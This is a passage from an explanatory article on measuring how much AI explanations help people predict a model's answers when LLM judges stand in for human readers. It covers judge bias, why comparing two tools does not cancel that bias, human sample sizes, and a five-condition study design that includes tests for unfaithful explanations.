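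A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee a saving either. If people and the judge each find 90% of explanations helpful but agree only by chance, the judge's average is exactly right, but its ratings have zero correlation with people's and add nothing. A researcher still can't skip the correction, because they would need the human results to know that the average is right.

When the human sample is very small, the correction itself becomes unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a software package that reports statistics for a model judge only if at least 15 items have human labels. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with biased and noisy judges, the package's corrected tests kept false positives at the intended rate. But 15 human results are far too few for a precise answer. With the standard deviation in the example, they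 would leave a margin of about 25 points either way.

### Why comparing two tools doesn't cancel the bias

It is tempting to think that a judge's bias cancels out when the aim is only to find the better of two tools. But as Kenny and colleagues worked out, a judge is certain to keep the human order only if its errors on the two differ by less than the tools do. If each tool's judged gain $J$ is the human gain $H$ plus a bias $b$, subtracting one tool's from the other's gives

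$$J_A - J_B = (H_A - H_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

The judged difference is the human difference plus the difference in bias. The bias cancels only if it is the same for both tools. In another invented example, it isn't:

| | Human gain | Judged gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Tool B | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| A minus B | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A model judge might rank tool A above tool B, even though B helps people more, because A writes long explanations full of facts that a model can use but a person skims over. Having the model judge more explanations would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong ranking.

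The same derivation applies to a single tool, because a simulation gain already compares two conditions, with and without explanations. If, without explanations, a judge predicts much as people do, but it uses explanations far better than they do, its bias differs between the conditions, and the measured gain includes the whole difference.

High agreement rules out only very large errors of this kind. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge whose verdicts match the truth at a rate $r$ can have a bias of up to $1-r$ in either direction. It is therefore certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$, which is 30 percentage points for a judge with 85% agreement. They also built a case in which the ranking is exactly reversed. GPT-4, with 84% accuracy, graded Claude Sonnet and imaginary versions of it made by replacing some of its wrong answers with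 right ones. Each replacement could only lower the grade, because it removed a mistake that GPT-4 shared.

That case is artificial, but unequal errors are common in simulated experiments. Hullman cites a 2025 study in which Cui and colleagues used language models to rerun 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Such false positives are especially worrying in research on explanations, because explanations often don't help. Hullman also describes a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time, because the errors were related to the variable under study.

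Each kind of explanation needs its own human sample, because a single correction shifts every score equally and can't change their order. In the example, subtracting the average bias of 0.085 from both judged gains leaves 0.065 for tool A and 0.015 for tool B, which is still the wrong order. Separate corrections give 0.02 for tool A and 0.06 for tool B, correctly putting tool B ahead.

Researchers also cannot rely on a general rule, such as removing a judge's preference for long answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges and found that three preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o had almost no preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length lowered a judge's score for picking out the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The score fell because people also rated the longer summaries higher, so the judge's preference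 was partly justified, which researchers could learn only from human ratings.

Adding judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with a majority of three and 48.2% with a majority of five.

Separate human samples remove the bias, but they may be too small to show which of two similar tools is better. With 100 human results per tool and the standard deviation used earlier, the difference between the tools has a margin of error of about 0.14. That margin is small enough to show that tool A's gain for people isn't 0.15, but too large to show that tool B is better by 0.04. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would require about 2,450 human results per tool. At a correlation of 0.2, using the judge would reduce that number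 by about 100.

### A study design

To compare tools A and B properly, a researcher should have people and the judge predict the target model's answers in five conditions: with no explanation, with tool A's explanation, with tool B's explanation, with an explanation tool A wrote for a different answer, and with one tool B wrote for a different answer. The judge works through thousands of questions, and people get a random sample of those questions from each condition.

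The condition without an explanation is needed to calculate the gain. The mismatched explanations show how much of the gain comes from having any text at all. This needs to be checked separately for people and model judges, because mismatched text made judges reject answers in the JUPE benchmark but didn't lower judges' confidence in the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues. If readers do as well with tool A's explanation of another answer as with the matching one, they are probably learning something general about the subject or the target model.

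Each person should see a question in only one condition, so that the effect of practice isn't mistaken for an effect of the explanation. People and the model judge should also follow the same rules about guessing, or the correction will partly reflect the difference in rules.

With 100 questions per condition and three people per question, the study needs 1,500 human answers, fewer than the 2,100 that Hase and Bansal collected. Three people per question is the minimum for the alternative annotator test. Researchers should fix the judge's prompt before anyone looks at these answers, because if they try several prompts and keep the one that best fits the human sample, they will underestimate the judge's error on answers outside that sample.

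The researcher should also test people and the model judge on a separate set of explanations, some of them known to be unfaithful. To get unfaithful ones, the researcher can plant hints in the target model's prompts and keep the cases where removing the hint changes the answer but the explanation gives another reason. The set also needs faithful explanations of similar length and style, or a reader could score well by rejecting everything. People and the judge label each explanation as faithful or unfaithful, and the researcher checks their labels against the experimental results. This shows how often each accepts an unfaithful explanation and whether they accept the same ones.

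For this task, the gold standard is the measured cause rather than the human answer. The correction works the same way, so a researcher could estimate how common unfaithful explanations are by having a model judge read thousands of explanations and testing a small random sample by experiment. But that sample has to come from the explanations being studied. A judge's error rate on planted hints can't correct its verdicts on ordinary explanations, where the causes are different and usually less obvious.

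The human readers should come from the audience that will use the tool. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any substitute for the people whose judgement counts, including badly instructed crowdworkers. If a tool is for doctors, laypeople's answers are another biased estimate of what doctors would understand. Correcting the judge towards those answers would make the result look better supported without making it right.

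Researchers need to recheck the correction whenever they use a new version of the judge, another target model or a rewritten explanation format, because each can change the bias. The only way to check is to collect a few dozen new human answers. If the correlation in the first sample is around 0.2, the researcher should leave the judge out of the estimate and spend the money on more readers.
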